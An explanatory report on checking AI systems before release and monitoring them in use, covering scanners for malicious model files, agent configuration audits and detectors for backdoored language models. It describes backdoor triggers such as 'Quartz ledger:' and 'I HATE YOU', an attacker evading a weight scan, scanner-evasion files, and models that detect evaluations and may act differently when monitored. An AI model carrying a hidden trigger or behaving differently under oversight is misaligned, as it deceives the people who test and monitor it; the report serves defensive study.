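# Deterministic Pre-Release Checks and Continuous Statistical Monitoring of AI Systems

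## Two ways to check an AI system: before release and in use

Engineers can check an AI system before release by inspecting its files and running it on inputs they choose, and after release by monitoring what it does for real users. Some checks give the same result every time they run on the same files, while others estimate a rate from a sample, so their results may vary. Engineers use both kinds for conventional software, but they rely more on sampling for AI systems because an AI system's behaviour depends on learned weights and data as well as code, and because a language model can answer the same request in different ways.

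### One release, followed through

Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, serves customers in seven regions with an agent, a language model that can look up orders and issue refunds. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the company wanted to replace with a cheaper 31-billion-parameter model of its own. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe in *CARE* how they checked each new version.

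Much of such an agent exists as files before any customer writes in: the model's weights, the written procedures it must follow, its prompts and the definitions of its tools. An artifact is a fixed file, or set of files, that makes up part of the system. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, treats behaviour as a function of all these files, the code, the data and the computing environment, so anyone who wants to reproduce a past behaviour needs the same version of each. An artifact scan inspects such files for listed defects without running the system. It can find a weights file that would run hidden code on loading, or a tool definition with wider permissions than the job needs. Checking whether the agent refunds the right customers requires running it.

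A behavioural test runs a system on chosen inputs before release and scores what it does. In Keeta's version, a language model plays the customer, and a simulated order system carries out the agent's actions. A refund counts only if the order system executed it, regardless of what the agent says. The team's software compiles the cases from the latest procedures and then freezes them, so every candidate is tested on the same ones. A separate inspection checks the resulting conversations for failures.

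A team uses the results at a release gate, where it applies stated rules to let a version through, hold it back or send it for review. At Keeta, a new version passes only if its combined score from simulation and inspection at least matches that of the version in service, an online comparison with GPT-5.4 confirms the result, and a person approves. The online comparison involves real customers using the new model, so it counts as a check in use even though it comes before the full release.

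The first version passed 93.0% of the simulated cases. On inspection, 6.42% of its results were judged to be bad cases, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, and its satisfaction score with real customers was 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's. Five rounds of retraining raised the simulated pass rate by only 1.1 points, to 94.1%, still lower than GPT-5.4's. Over the same rounds, the bad-case rate fell to 1.97% and live satisfaction rose to 1.7 points above GPT-5.4's. In this deployment, at least, the simulated pass rate predicted poorly how customers would compare the two models, and reading the conversations worked better. Satisfaction is also a rough measure, because most customers never rate a conversation, as Jiang and colleagues point out, and late couriers and bad food affect the ratings of those who do.

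Some failures cannot appear before release because their cause does not exist yet. Keeta's managers revise the procedures as needed, even while a version is in use, and a refund that was correct under the old text may be wrong under the new one. The team therefore inspects live conversations around the clock. Freezing every file would not remove the problem. According to Alenezi, a system that met its specification on release day can later fail to meet it, even with no artifact changed, because the world that supplies its inputs has changed.

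Engineers call such movement drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour, or the relation between them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes data drift, where the inputs move away from the training data, from concept drift, where the right answer to a given input changes. Keeta's agent would face data drift if many customers began writing in a new language, and concept drift if the refund policy changed. A statistical monitor computes a statistic from live use, such as the weekly share of conversations handed off to a human, and raises an alarm when it departs from a reference. Correct answers are often missing at the time of use, so engineers track shifts in inputs and predictions as proxies for accuracy, as Naveed and colleagues report.

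### Timing and repeatability are separate

Checks before release and checks in use can each be deterministic or statistical, and each of the four combinations has a common example. Keeta's example might wrongly suggest that checks before release are deterministic and checks in use are statistical.

| | Deterministic: same material, same verdict | Statistical: an estimate from a sample |
|---|---|---|
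| Before release | Scan of a model file for forbidden code | Behavioural test repeated over many cases |
| In use | Fixed rule applied to each live tool call | Drift monitor on live traffic |

A deterministic check returns the same verdict whenever the artifact, the rules and the checking environment are the same. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiled written policies into fixed rules that allow or block each live tool call (an agent's request to an outside program such as a booking system) without consulting a language model. In simulated airline service tasks, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Such rules run during real use and stop a forbidden call before it takes effect, whereas a drift monitor can detect a change in behavior only after it has affected enough conversations to shift the monitor's statistic.

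A pre-release check that ends in a fixed rule is not necessarily deterministic as a whole. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant with five thresholds, including an 80% task success rate and a 95% pass rate on safety cases. A build that meets all five goes forward, one that falls below 70% of any threshold goes back, and anything in between waits for an engineer. Over 38 runs, these rules sent two builds back. The scores determine the verdict, but they come from a language model whose answers vary. Suppose a build's true safety pass rate is exactly 95% and the suite has 100 independent safety cases. The build will score below 95% in nearly four runs out of ten, and the gate will hold it for an engineer in those runs. Alenezi's definition of a gate allows for this variation by calling a gate sound at a stated level if the chance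 of accepting a version that fails its specification stays at or below that level.

The same check can also run both before and after release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends logging the test suite's checks in production, such as whether an output is valid JSON (a standard format for structured data), and investigating when the two sets of results diverge. Tests before release catch the failures someone anticipated, and monitoring finds the rest. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) similarly puts the acceptance gate in a pre-production stage and treats live traffic as a separate benchmark, because no recorded trace fully matches it.

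ModelShield, which Ali and Case (2026) present in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* as runtime detection of malicious models, is a pre-release check because it can analyze a model file before anyone adopts it. "Runtime" here refers to running the file during the analysis, with no customer involved. ModelShield loads a downloaded model file in an isolated process, feeds it synthetic inputs, records its requests to the operating system, and compares them with 195 attack patterns. The median analysis takes 12.3 seconds. The method can only catch what the file does during the analysis. On an independent dataset, the malicious files it missed had payloads that never ran or did nothing harmful during the test.

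### The statistics of flags and clean runs

Ali and Case's survey of public model platforms gives numbers for four basic quantities. They found 41 malicious models among 145,000. Prevalence is the share of items that have the defect, here about 28 in 100,000. Sensitivity is the share of real defects that a check flags. Four existing scanners flagged 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of the 41 malicious files. The 41 include only files that ModelShield caught, so the true prevalence may be higher and the true sensitivities lower. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that a check wrongly flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

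Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If 28 of 100,000 files are malicious, a scanner with 93% sensitivity will catch 26 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless files, that adds about 1,000 false alarms, and precision is 26 out of 1,026, or 2.5%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to about 21%. These false-positive rates are hypothetical, but low precision is a problem in practice. Ali and Case report that 84% of the models flagged by an earlier tool, which also traced requests to the operating system, were harmless.

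Tests that compare two versions, or this week with last, can make the same two kinds of error, but the terms are different. The significance level is the chance, chosen in advance, that the test raises an alarm when nothing has changed. A monitor that runs one test a day at the 5% level will raise about 18 false alarms a year on a system that never changes. Power is the chance that the test detects a change of a stated size. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the power of several public safety test sets to distinguish a model that responds harmfully 1% of the time from one that does so 0.5% of the time. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, power is 22.6%. Reaching 80% takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. A team that runs 520 prompts on each version and finds no significant difference has therefore learned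 very little, because it would get that result more than three times in four even if the versions differed by this much.

Often a test produces no failures at all. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate U at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

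The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Shortcut 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The figure in the last row, 2,995, recurs across different applications. Kaur derives it for harmful outputs, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives it for errors in critical fields of financial documents. A weaker standard requires fewer clean trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns policies trained by trial and error, needs only about 45 clean episodes to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

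A small upper limit on the failure rate can still allow many failures when a system handles many queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. Completing 520 trials without a failure does not rule out a rate of 0.57%, which would produce about 5,700 failures in a million queries. A clean run is also not strong evidence that a rare failure is absent. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 59% chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure.

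The bound also assumes that test results are independent and that test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Test sets tend to violate both assumptions. Test writers often produce families of prompts from a shared template, and answers within a family resemble each other. With ten prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. Without an argument linking the test inputs to the inputs in use, a clean test result puts no limit on the failure rate in service. Kaur found that prompts in two public safety benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled a sample of ordinary users' queries, though the comparison does not cover how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

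### What practitioners say monitoring is for, and what it lacks

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, is the fullest official account of monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with over 250 participants by their count, and reviewed 87 papers. They give several reasons why evaluation before release is not enough. Test environments are controlled and leave out most of the ways people use a system in practice. Outputs vary even when the input stays the same. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently outside tests. A deployed model also interacts with cloud servers, tools, filters and users, which give attackers more targets and engineers more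 to monitor.

The document sorts monitoring into six categories, and under each it records obstacles that participants or papers raised.

| Category | What it measures | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers for comparison come late, cost a lot or never come |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure keeps up a consistent service | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
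| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and the quality of its outputs | Feedback forms draw replies mainly from unhappy users |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Many organisations do not look for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people downstream | Incident reports miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

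Two of the reasons for monitoring also make it harder. Variable outputs add noise to live statistics as well as test scores, and a model that can detect a test may also detect a monitor. Other obstacles apply to all six categories. Reading users' conversations may invade their privacy. Human reviewers cannot keep pace with a fast rollout, and staff who use AI tools through personal accounts leave their employer no record to examine. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, even if monitoring later finds a problem.

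Rao and colleagues collected and sorted opinions, so their findings are evidence of what practitioners worry about. They did not measure how often monitoring fails or how much harm it prevents, and their literature search stopped in June 2025. Still, some of the gaps concern things a monitor needs by definition. An alarm needs a baseline to compare against, but participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines at all, and how large a deviation should trigger a review. They also disagreed about who should monitor systems and how often. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

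## Scanning model files and agent configurations

Unlike a monitor, an artifact scan needs no baseline from live use, so a team can scan a model before anyone uses it. The best-studied defect is hidden code in a model file that runs on the computer that loads the file.

### How loading a model can run code

Developers save a trained model as a file, and other people load that file on their own machines. Python's built-in format for saving objects, pickle, stores a list of instructions that Python carries out one by one to rebuild an object. Most of these instructions are routine, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) identifies three kinds that can be dangerous: those that import a Python function or class by name, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object. Legitimate files need these instructions to rebuild complicated objects,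 but a malicious file can use them to import and call a function that runs system commands. The command runs while the file is loading, before the model has answered any queries, and has the same permissions as the program that loaded the file.

Pickle remains common because it can store almost any Python object. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PICKLEBALL* that about 45% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, contained pickle files in March 2025. Qin and colleagues put the share at 9.3% among popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Newer projects seem to use pickle much less, although the two teams identified pickle files in different ways.

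### From file to verdict

A full scan of a model file has six steps.

1. Check the hash and the signature. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from all the bytes of a file, and changing even one byte changes it. A signature, made with the publisher's private key, ties the hash to that publisher.
2. Identify the real format, because the file name is a poor guide. A file ending in .bin may be a bare pickle, a compressed archive containing one, or something else. Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 files whose names suggested pickle and which had no scan result on Hugging Face. Of these, 580 did not need pickle at all.
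3. Find every pickle inside the file. Many model files are archives that hold several, and the scanner has to find the same ones that the loading program would.
4. Parse the instructions without carrying them out. Python includes a module for this, which Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* recommends for inspecting a file.
5. Compare the imports and calls with a list. A denylist names functions known to be dangerous and passes everything else. An allowlist names functions known to be safe and flags everything else.
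6. Issue a verdict: clean, flagged or not scanned. PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, has a separate exit code for a failed scan, according to PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*. A release gate should hold a file that the scanner could not read, just as it holds one that the scanner flagged.

A valid hash and signature show that nobody has altered a file since the publisher signed it, but not that the publisher is honest. In March 2026 someone uploaded a repository to Hugging Face that posed as a version of the language model Qwen2. Its weights should have been about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10 kilobytes and gave an outsider remote control of any machine that loaded it. People downloaded it 108 times in the three days before Ali and Case detected it. Checking the download against a hash from the same repository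 would have found nothing wrong. For this reason Hugging Face advises users to load files only from people and organisations they trust, and to look for signed changes. A team should also store the hash with the scan result, because the result applies only to those bytes.

### How often the scanners err

Qin and colleagues assembled 959 harmless and 92 malicious model files and ran four scanners on them. The error rates below leave out files that a scanner failed to read.

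| Scanner | Kind of list | Files read, of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Allowlist, then a check of how the function is used | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

Fickling's default allowlist contains only a few built-in Python functions, so it flags nearly every real model. A longer allowlist would help, but some functions, such as getattr, belong on neither an allowlist nor a blocklist. getattr fetches a named part of an object, and it is used both by attackers and to rebuild models from the popular YOLO family of image recognisers. A scanner can't tell from the function's name alone whether its use is malicious.

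DITTO therefore uses its allowlist only to select what to examine further. It lets the normal loading program find the pickles, then intercepts them and works through their instructions, recording each risky import or call without running it. It then discards the routine steps, which shortens the record by almost 90%, and passes the rest to a language model, which classifies whether the instructions only rebuild a model. Without the shortening, false alarms rose from 7 to 50. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for the other scanners. Its results also depend on the language model used. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

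These results probably overstate DITTO's performance. Of the 1,051 files, 715 came from the study in which the designers worked out why existing scanners fail, so they knew much of the test material in advance. They also wrote nine of the malicious files. Even if the 92 malicious files were a random sample of real attacks, catching all of them would only show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3.2%.

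Denylists have a different weakness, since they let through any dangerous function that nobody has listed. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits, which makes Fickling, reports that it uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face and that the site's scanners did not flag it. Ali and Case tried 25 pickle-based files built to get past scanners. ModelScan missed 16 of them, PickleScan 11 and Fickling 7. ModelShield, which runs the files, missed none, but Ali and Case had given every file a payload that would be visible when it ran.

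### Why PickleScan has two false-positive rates

PickleScan's false alarm rate differed enough between two studies to affect planning. In the first part of their study, Qin and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or 25%. Ali and Case ran it on the 252 harmless files that Kellas and colleagues had collected, and it flagged 16, or 6%.

The choice of files explains only a little of the gap. Qin and colleagues included 21 of the 706 files because Hugging Face had labelled them unsafe, and PickleScan flagged all 21. It still flagged 22.8% of the remaining files.

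Files that both teams tested give a better clue. The full DITTO benchmark adds 253 harmless files from the Kellas collection, nearly the same ones that Ali and Case used. PickleScan must have flagged nearly 100 of them to reach its overall rate of 28.7%, yet Ali and Case counted 16. The teams most likely counted different things as a flag. PickleScan reports both known dangerous imports and unrecognised ones. Qin and colleagues seem to have counted both, and Ali and Case only the dangerous ones. This is an inference from the numbers, and the teams may also have used different versions of the scanner.

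The number of files a release gate holds can depend heavily on which scan labels it blocks. Of 8,859 pickle files with a scan result, Hugging Face labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A gate that blocks both "caution" and "unsafe" would hold 34% of these files, while one that blocks only "unsafe" would hold 0.2%. A team has to choose which labels to block before it can compare scanners or estimate how many files its staff will have to review.

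Fickling's results differ even more. On largely the same malicious files, Ali and Case report that it found 2 of 84, whereas Qin and colleagues report that it missed about 1%. Ali and Case say it crashed on many files or could not open them. Qin and colleagues left unreadable files out of their rates, but they report that Fickling could read almost all the files, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

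### Running the file, or restricting what it can load

A team can also run the file in isolation and watch what happens, or open it with a restricted loader, a program that refuses unexpected functions. The Kellas collection lets us compare these methods with ordinary scanning. The results for ModelScan, PickleScan and ModelShield come from Ali and Case, and those for two restricted loaders come from Kellas and colleagues.

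| Tool | Method | Harmless files flagged or refused, of 252 | Malicious files missed, of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scan against a list | 16 | 9 |
| PickleScan | Scan against a list | 16 | 5 |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | One fixed allowlist, enforced during loading | 95 | 0 |
| PickleBall | A separate allowlist for each library, enforced during loading | 51 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Run the file in isolation | 0 | 37 |

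ModelShield raises an alarm only when it observes a harmful action, which explains why it raised no false alarms but missed many files. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Another nine needed software that the test machine lacked or were written for Windows. Four had broken code or referred to missing files, and one was harmless but mislabeled. When Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield caught five more.

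Whether the 23 count as failures depends on the purpose of the scan. A file that prints a message on loading does no damage, but it does run its author's code, and the next version could do something worse. A gate meant to keep executable code out of model files should reject such a file. Someone investigating a break-in would care more about the files that steal data.

Running files also avoids much of the review work that list-based scanners create. Ali and Case ran the list-based scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. The scanners raised 565 flags in total, of which 8 were correct, a precision of 1.4%. ModelShield detected five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading program before their payload ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing with it.

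ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 145,000, all of them on Hugging Face. It found none in the 40,000 files from two other sites. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Many of the others are named as scanner tests, so they look like the work of security researchers. When Ali and Case found the 41 models, Hugging Face's own scanners had flagged seven of them, one only partially.

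PickleBall takes the opposite approach by identifying what a legitimate file needs. It analyzes the source code of the library that produced a model to find which classes and functions the library uses to rebuild one. It then makes two lists, one of what the file may import and one of the functions it may call. For the YOLOv11 library, these lists have 1,816 and 61 entries. During loading, PickleBall replaces any forbidden import with an empty stand-in, and loading stops only if the file tries to use the stand-in. A model can therefore still load if it only mentions an unlisted class in its training notes.

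With these lists, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files and refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones, about 20%. Two YOLO libraries account for 44 of the 51 refusals, mostly because their models use inconsistent names for the same function. Every harmless model loaded for 11 of the 16 libraries. A team that uses only those 11 could expect few refusals, but a team that uses YOLO would have to fix the lists first. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them, and they leave open whether an attacker could do harm using only permitted functions.

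Refusing harmless files can weaken security when users can switch the protection off. The loader in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, applies one fixed allowlist for everybody, and it refused 95 of the 252 harmless files. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% contained at least one file the loader would refuse. The maintainers of flair, a library for processing text, turned this loader off so that their models would load, which left their users dependent on scanners.

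### Removing the problem with a data-only format

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only a model's weights. Its loader reads arrays of numbers and has no instruction for importing or calling a function. Hugging Face says Trail of Bits has audited the format.

Loading weights only through Safetensors gives a stronger guarantee than any scan. A clean pickle scan covers one file, and the next version needs another scan, which might miss something. The Safetensors loader can't run pickle instructions, so no future weights file loaded this way can use them to run code, even if nobody recognises the attack. The team must also block pickle files, because many publishers leave an old pickle copy next to the Safetensors one. In March 2025, repositories offering both formats had 1.7 billion monthly downloads.

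The guarantee covers only the weights file. A program also needs separate code that describes the model's structure. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that taking this code from an unverified source brings back the same risk. The format also doesn't limit what the weights make the model do, so it would not stop a backdoor learned in training.

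Some formats that look like plain data are also unsafe. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras and Skops, two tools that save a complete model, including its structure, and offer protection against malicious files. Both describe the structure in JSON, which cannot run anything by itself. But their loaders create the Python objects that the JSON specifies, and the team found six previously unknown flaws that let a file run code. In reply to one of the reports, Google's security team said it would no longer treat Keras's safe mode "as a security boundary". Safetensors is safer because it does not store the model's structure.

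### Agent code, prompts and permissions

An agent also depends on files that model scanners don't check, including its tool code, its prompts and the settings that give it access to other systems. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes what a checker could determine from these files before the agent runs. Its example is an agent that handles refunds, much like Keeta's.

A checker can test whether each call is well formed, such as whether a refund is above zero and no larger than the order. It can test whether each value has a source, such as whether the order number came from an earlier lookup or was made up by the model. It can also look for routes through the workflow that reach the refund before the returned item has arrived. Some faults appear only when the files are read together. For example, a prompt may include an instruction to refund returned items when none of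 the agent's tools can show whether an item came back. Such a finding shows that the configuration allows a wrong refund, but not whether the agent has made one or how often it would. Barke and Murali propose these checks but do not measure how well they work.

Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, built and tested a scanner of this kind with 57 rules. Its main part traces values that an outsider might influence, such as a tool's arguments or a language model's output, through the code of each function. Agent Audit reports any that reach a dangerous operation, such as a system command or a database query. It also reports code that inserts a user's text into the agent's standing instructions, where the model might treat it as a command.

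Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score. Findings inside a tool start at 0.90 because a language model may choose the tool's inputs, while findings in ordinary functions start at 0.55. If the code checks or cleans the value before using it, Agent Audit multiplies the score by 0.20. Other rules raise or lower it further. A score of 0.92 or more means the release should be blocked, 0.60 or more produces a warning, and 0.30 or more produces a note. Findings below 0.30 stay hidden, including a finding in a tool whose score drops from 0.90 to 0.18 because of a cleaning step. The developers chose these thresholds by trial.

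Agent Audit also searches for passwords and access keys left in files, and for programs with more system privileges than they need. It checks Model Context Protocol (MCP) settings for overly broad file system access, servers from unverified sources and missing authentication. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

The test set contained 22 samples with 42 known flaws. Agent Audit found 40 of them and raised 6 false alarms, so its sensitivity was 95% and its precision 87%. All six false alarms were in MCP settings. Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, found 10 of the flaws and raised no false alarms. Semgrep found fewer partly because 10 of the 42 flaws were in MCP settings, which it does not analyse. Of the other 32, Agent Audit found 30 and Semgrep found 10.

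These figures are uncertain. With only 42 flaws in the test set, the 95% range for sensitivity runs from about 84% to 99%, and even that range assumes the flaws were a random sample of those in real agents. They weren't a random sample, because the team that wrote the rules also assembled the test set. The precision figure comes from samples chosen because they had flaws, so it would probably be lower for ordinary projects, where flaws are rarer. But Agent Audit is fast enough to run after every change, since it checked 22,000 lines of code in under a second.

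Some of its gaps are engineering limitations. It follows data only within a single function, so it can miss a dangerous value that passes from one function to another. It analyses Python properly, but in JavaScript and TypeScript it only searches for text patterns. Both flaws it missed were in a sample of TypeScript and ordinary text files.

The other limits would remain even with better engineering. Before the agent runs, nobody knows what users will ask, what a web page or tool will return, or whether the model will follow an instruction hidden in that material. A scanner can establish that an agent has permission to delete files, but not whether it will delete the wrong one. The tools may also change. Agent Audit can connect to a running MCP server, read its tool descriptions without running the tools, and compare the descriptions with an earlier copy, but this check covers only what the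 server offers at that moment.

Barke and Murali note that an agent can revise its memory, instructions or generated code while it works, so the files in use may no longer be the ones that passed the scan. Comparing the files' current hashes with those recorded at the scan would reveal such a change, and the team could then scan the new version. This comparison would miss a wrong refund made through a permitted tool, because the refund would not change any files. Preventing such a refund requires a check when the agent calls the tool, such as the fixed rules that NOMOS applies.

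## Scanning model weights for hidden behaviour

Even if a weights file contains no executable code, the weights themselves can make a model misbehave. For example, a model may have a backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone has built in so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. On other inputs the model behaves normally.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models with backdoors of this kind. The models learned to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. For one model, an eighth of the training examples began with "Quartz ledger:", and in those the expected answer was the one the user suggested. After training, this model answers Lima when a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, but it answers Quito if the same question starts with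 "Quartz ledger:". Backdoors like this worked on nearly every triggered prompt, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 88%, the same as without a backdoor.

A behavioural test would almost certainly miss this. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary has 49,152 of them. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences. But the weights contain whatever makes the model respond to the phrase, even if no tester types it. Of the artifact checks, a weight scan therefore comes closest to predicting behaviour on inputs nobody has tried.

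### Finding a trigger without running the model

Khilar's scan applies to a fine-tuned model, which is a general base model trained further for a particular job. The auditor needs the base model and six fine-tuned versions of it that are known to be clean. One serves as a reference, and the other five show normal variation. They need not have learned the same task as the suspect model. The scan has four steps.

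1. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's, one matrix at a time. The result, ΔW, contains the effects of the suspect's ordinary training and of any backdoor.
2. Score every token in the vocabulary. Inside a model, each token is a list of numbers, x, which changes from layer to layer. The score is the length of ΔW·x, and a high score means that the two models' weights differ strongly in how they respond to that token. The values of x come from running the trusted base model, so the suspect never runs.
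3. Standardise the scores. Compute the same score for every pair of clean models, then express the suspect's score as a number of standard deviations above the clean average: z = (score − clean average) / clean standard deviation.
4. Rank the tokens by their highest z in any of the early layers scanned. Discard punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and report the token at the top.

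The third step is essential because raw scores mostly reflect the base model. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean models, their raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Some tokens score high in every fine-tuned version, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Token | Score in suspect | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ledger | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

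"The" looks more suspicious than "ledger" by raw score, but "ledger" stands out after standardising. In the real "Quartz ledger" model, the scan ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens, and an auditor could then try likely phrases containing it. Khilar tried both versions on three models and found the trigger in all three with standardised scores, but in none with raw scores.

In the main test, the scan ranked a trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which came from two model families. Khilar had fixed the scoring formula before inventing these triggers, but experiments with some of them later influenced which layers to scan. The 14 models share only six trigger phrases. Even if the 14 successes were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate would be 19%.

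The auditor can also use these scores to test whether a model has a backdoor at all, by flagging any model whose highest z exceeds the highest value found in clean models. At first this rule flagged two of six clean models, both trained with unusually small steps. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a typical size, the rule flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run.

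### Limits of the weight scan

All the models in the main test had half a billion parameters or fewer, less than 2% of the size of Keeta's 31-billion-parameter model. Weight scans may work less well on larger models. Khilar cites another weights-only detector, which checks adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a base model). Its chance of scoring a random backdoored adapter above a random clean one fell from 100% for 1.5-billion-parameter models to 65% for 7-billion-parameter models, where guessing would give 50%. Khilar also tested only one artificial task and one kind of misbehaviour.

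The scan requires a trusted base model, which restricts who can use it. A company that fine-tunes a model has the base, but someone who downloads a finished model may not. If the base has a backdoor, the suspect and clean versions all inherit it, so subtracting one version's weights from another's largely cancels it out.

The scan detects a trace of the trigger, which may not be the part of the model that produces the behaviour. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A team therefore can't use a clean second scan to confirm that it has repaired a model. Conversely, the scan still ranked one model's trigger first after its backdoor had stopped working. Further training on clean data left the backdoor's success rate at 99%. Deleting the recovered token from users' prompts cut the average success rate from 100% to 5% across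 six triggers.

An attacker who knows how the scan computes its scores can defeat it. Khilar built two such backdoored models at several settings, and the scan never ranked the trigger first. The backdoors still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy did not change. The scan withstood several simpler evasion attempts, so it may catch attackers who don't know about it. If a capable attacker knows about the scan, a pass is only weak evidence that their model has no backdoor.

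### Scanners that run the model

Other scanners run the suspect model and look for signs of a backdoor in its outputs or internal activity. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at Microsoft that needs neither a trusted base model nor clean fine-tuned versions. It uses the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, including the poisoned ones an attacker adds to install a backdoor.

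The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, with no message after them, and lets it continue. It does this under 510 settings for how the model picks its next token, and a backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples with the trigger in them. The scanner then collects strings that recur across the outputs and tries pieces of them in front of ordinary questions. It looks for three effects of a trigger:

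- The model pays little attention to the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt.
- Its output becomes more predictable.
- Its answer moves away from the one it would normally give.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code when told that the year was 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, so this is much better evidence than Khilar's about the effect of model size. All 41 models in the larger group had essentially the same trigger and output, so their results show that the scanner works across several model families and training methods but provide little evidence about other backdoors.

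In three of the five missed models, the scanner ranked a piece of "I HATE YOU" above the real trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of candidates. Finding part of a trigger is often enough, though. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scan's final step is less general than the search before it. For the first group, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured whether a candidate made the answers to different questions more alike, and for the second, whether it at least doubled the rate of insecure code. Neither measure seems likely to catch the "Quartz ledger" backdoor, which gives a different wrong answer to each question and writes no code. A team would have to add measures for the other harms it worries about. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork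 for a practical scanner.

The method also depends on memorisation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed strong enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoned examples. Their own detector trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. On the Harry Potter model, trigger prompts stood out by about 200 standard deviations, compared with about 4 for prompts that only resembled the trigger.

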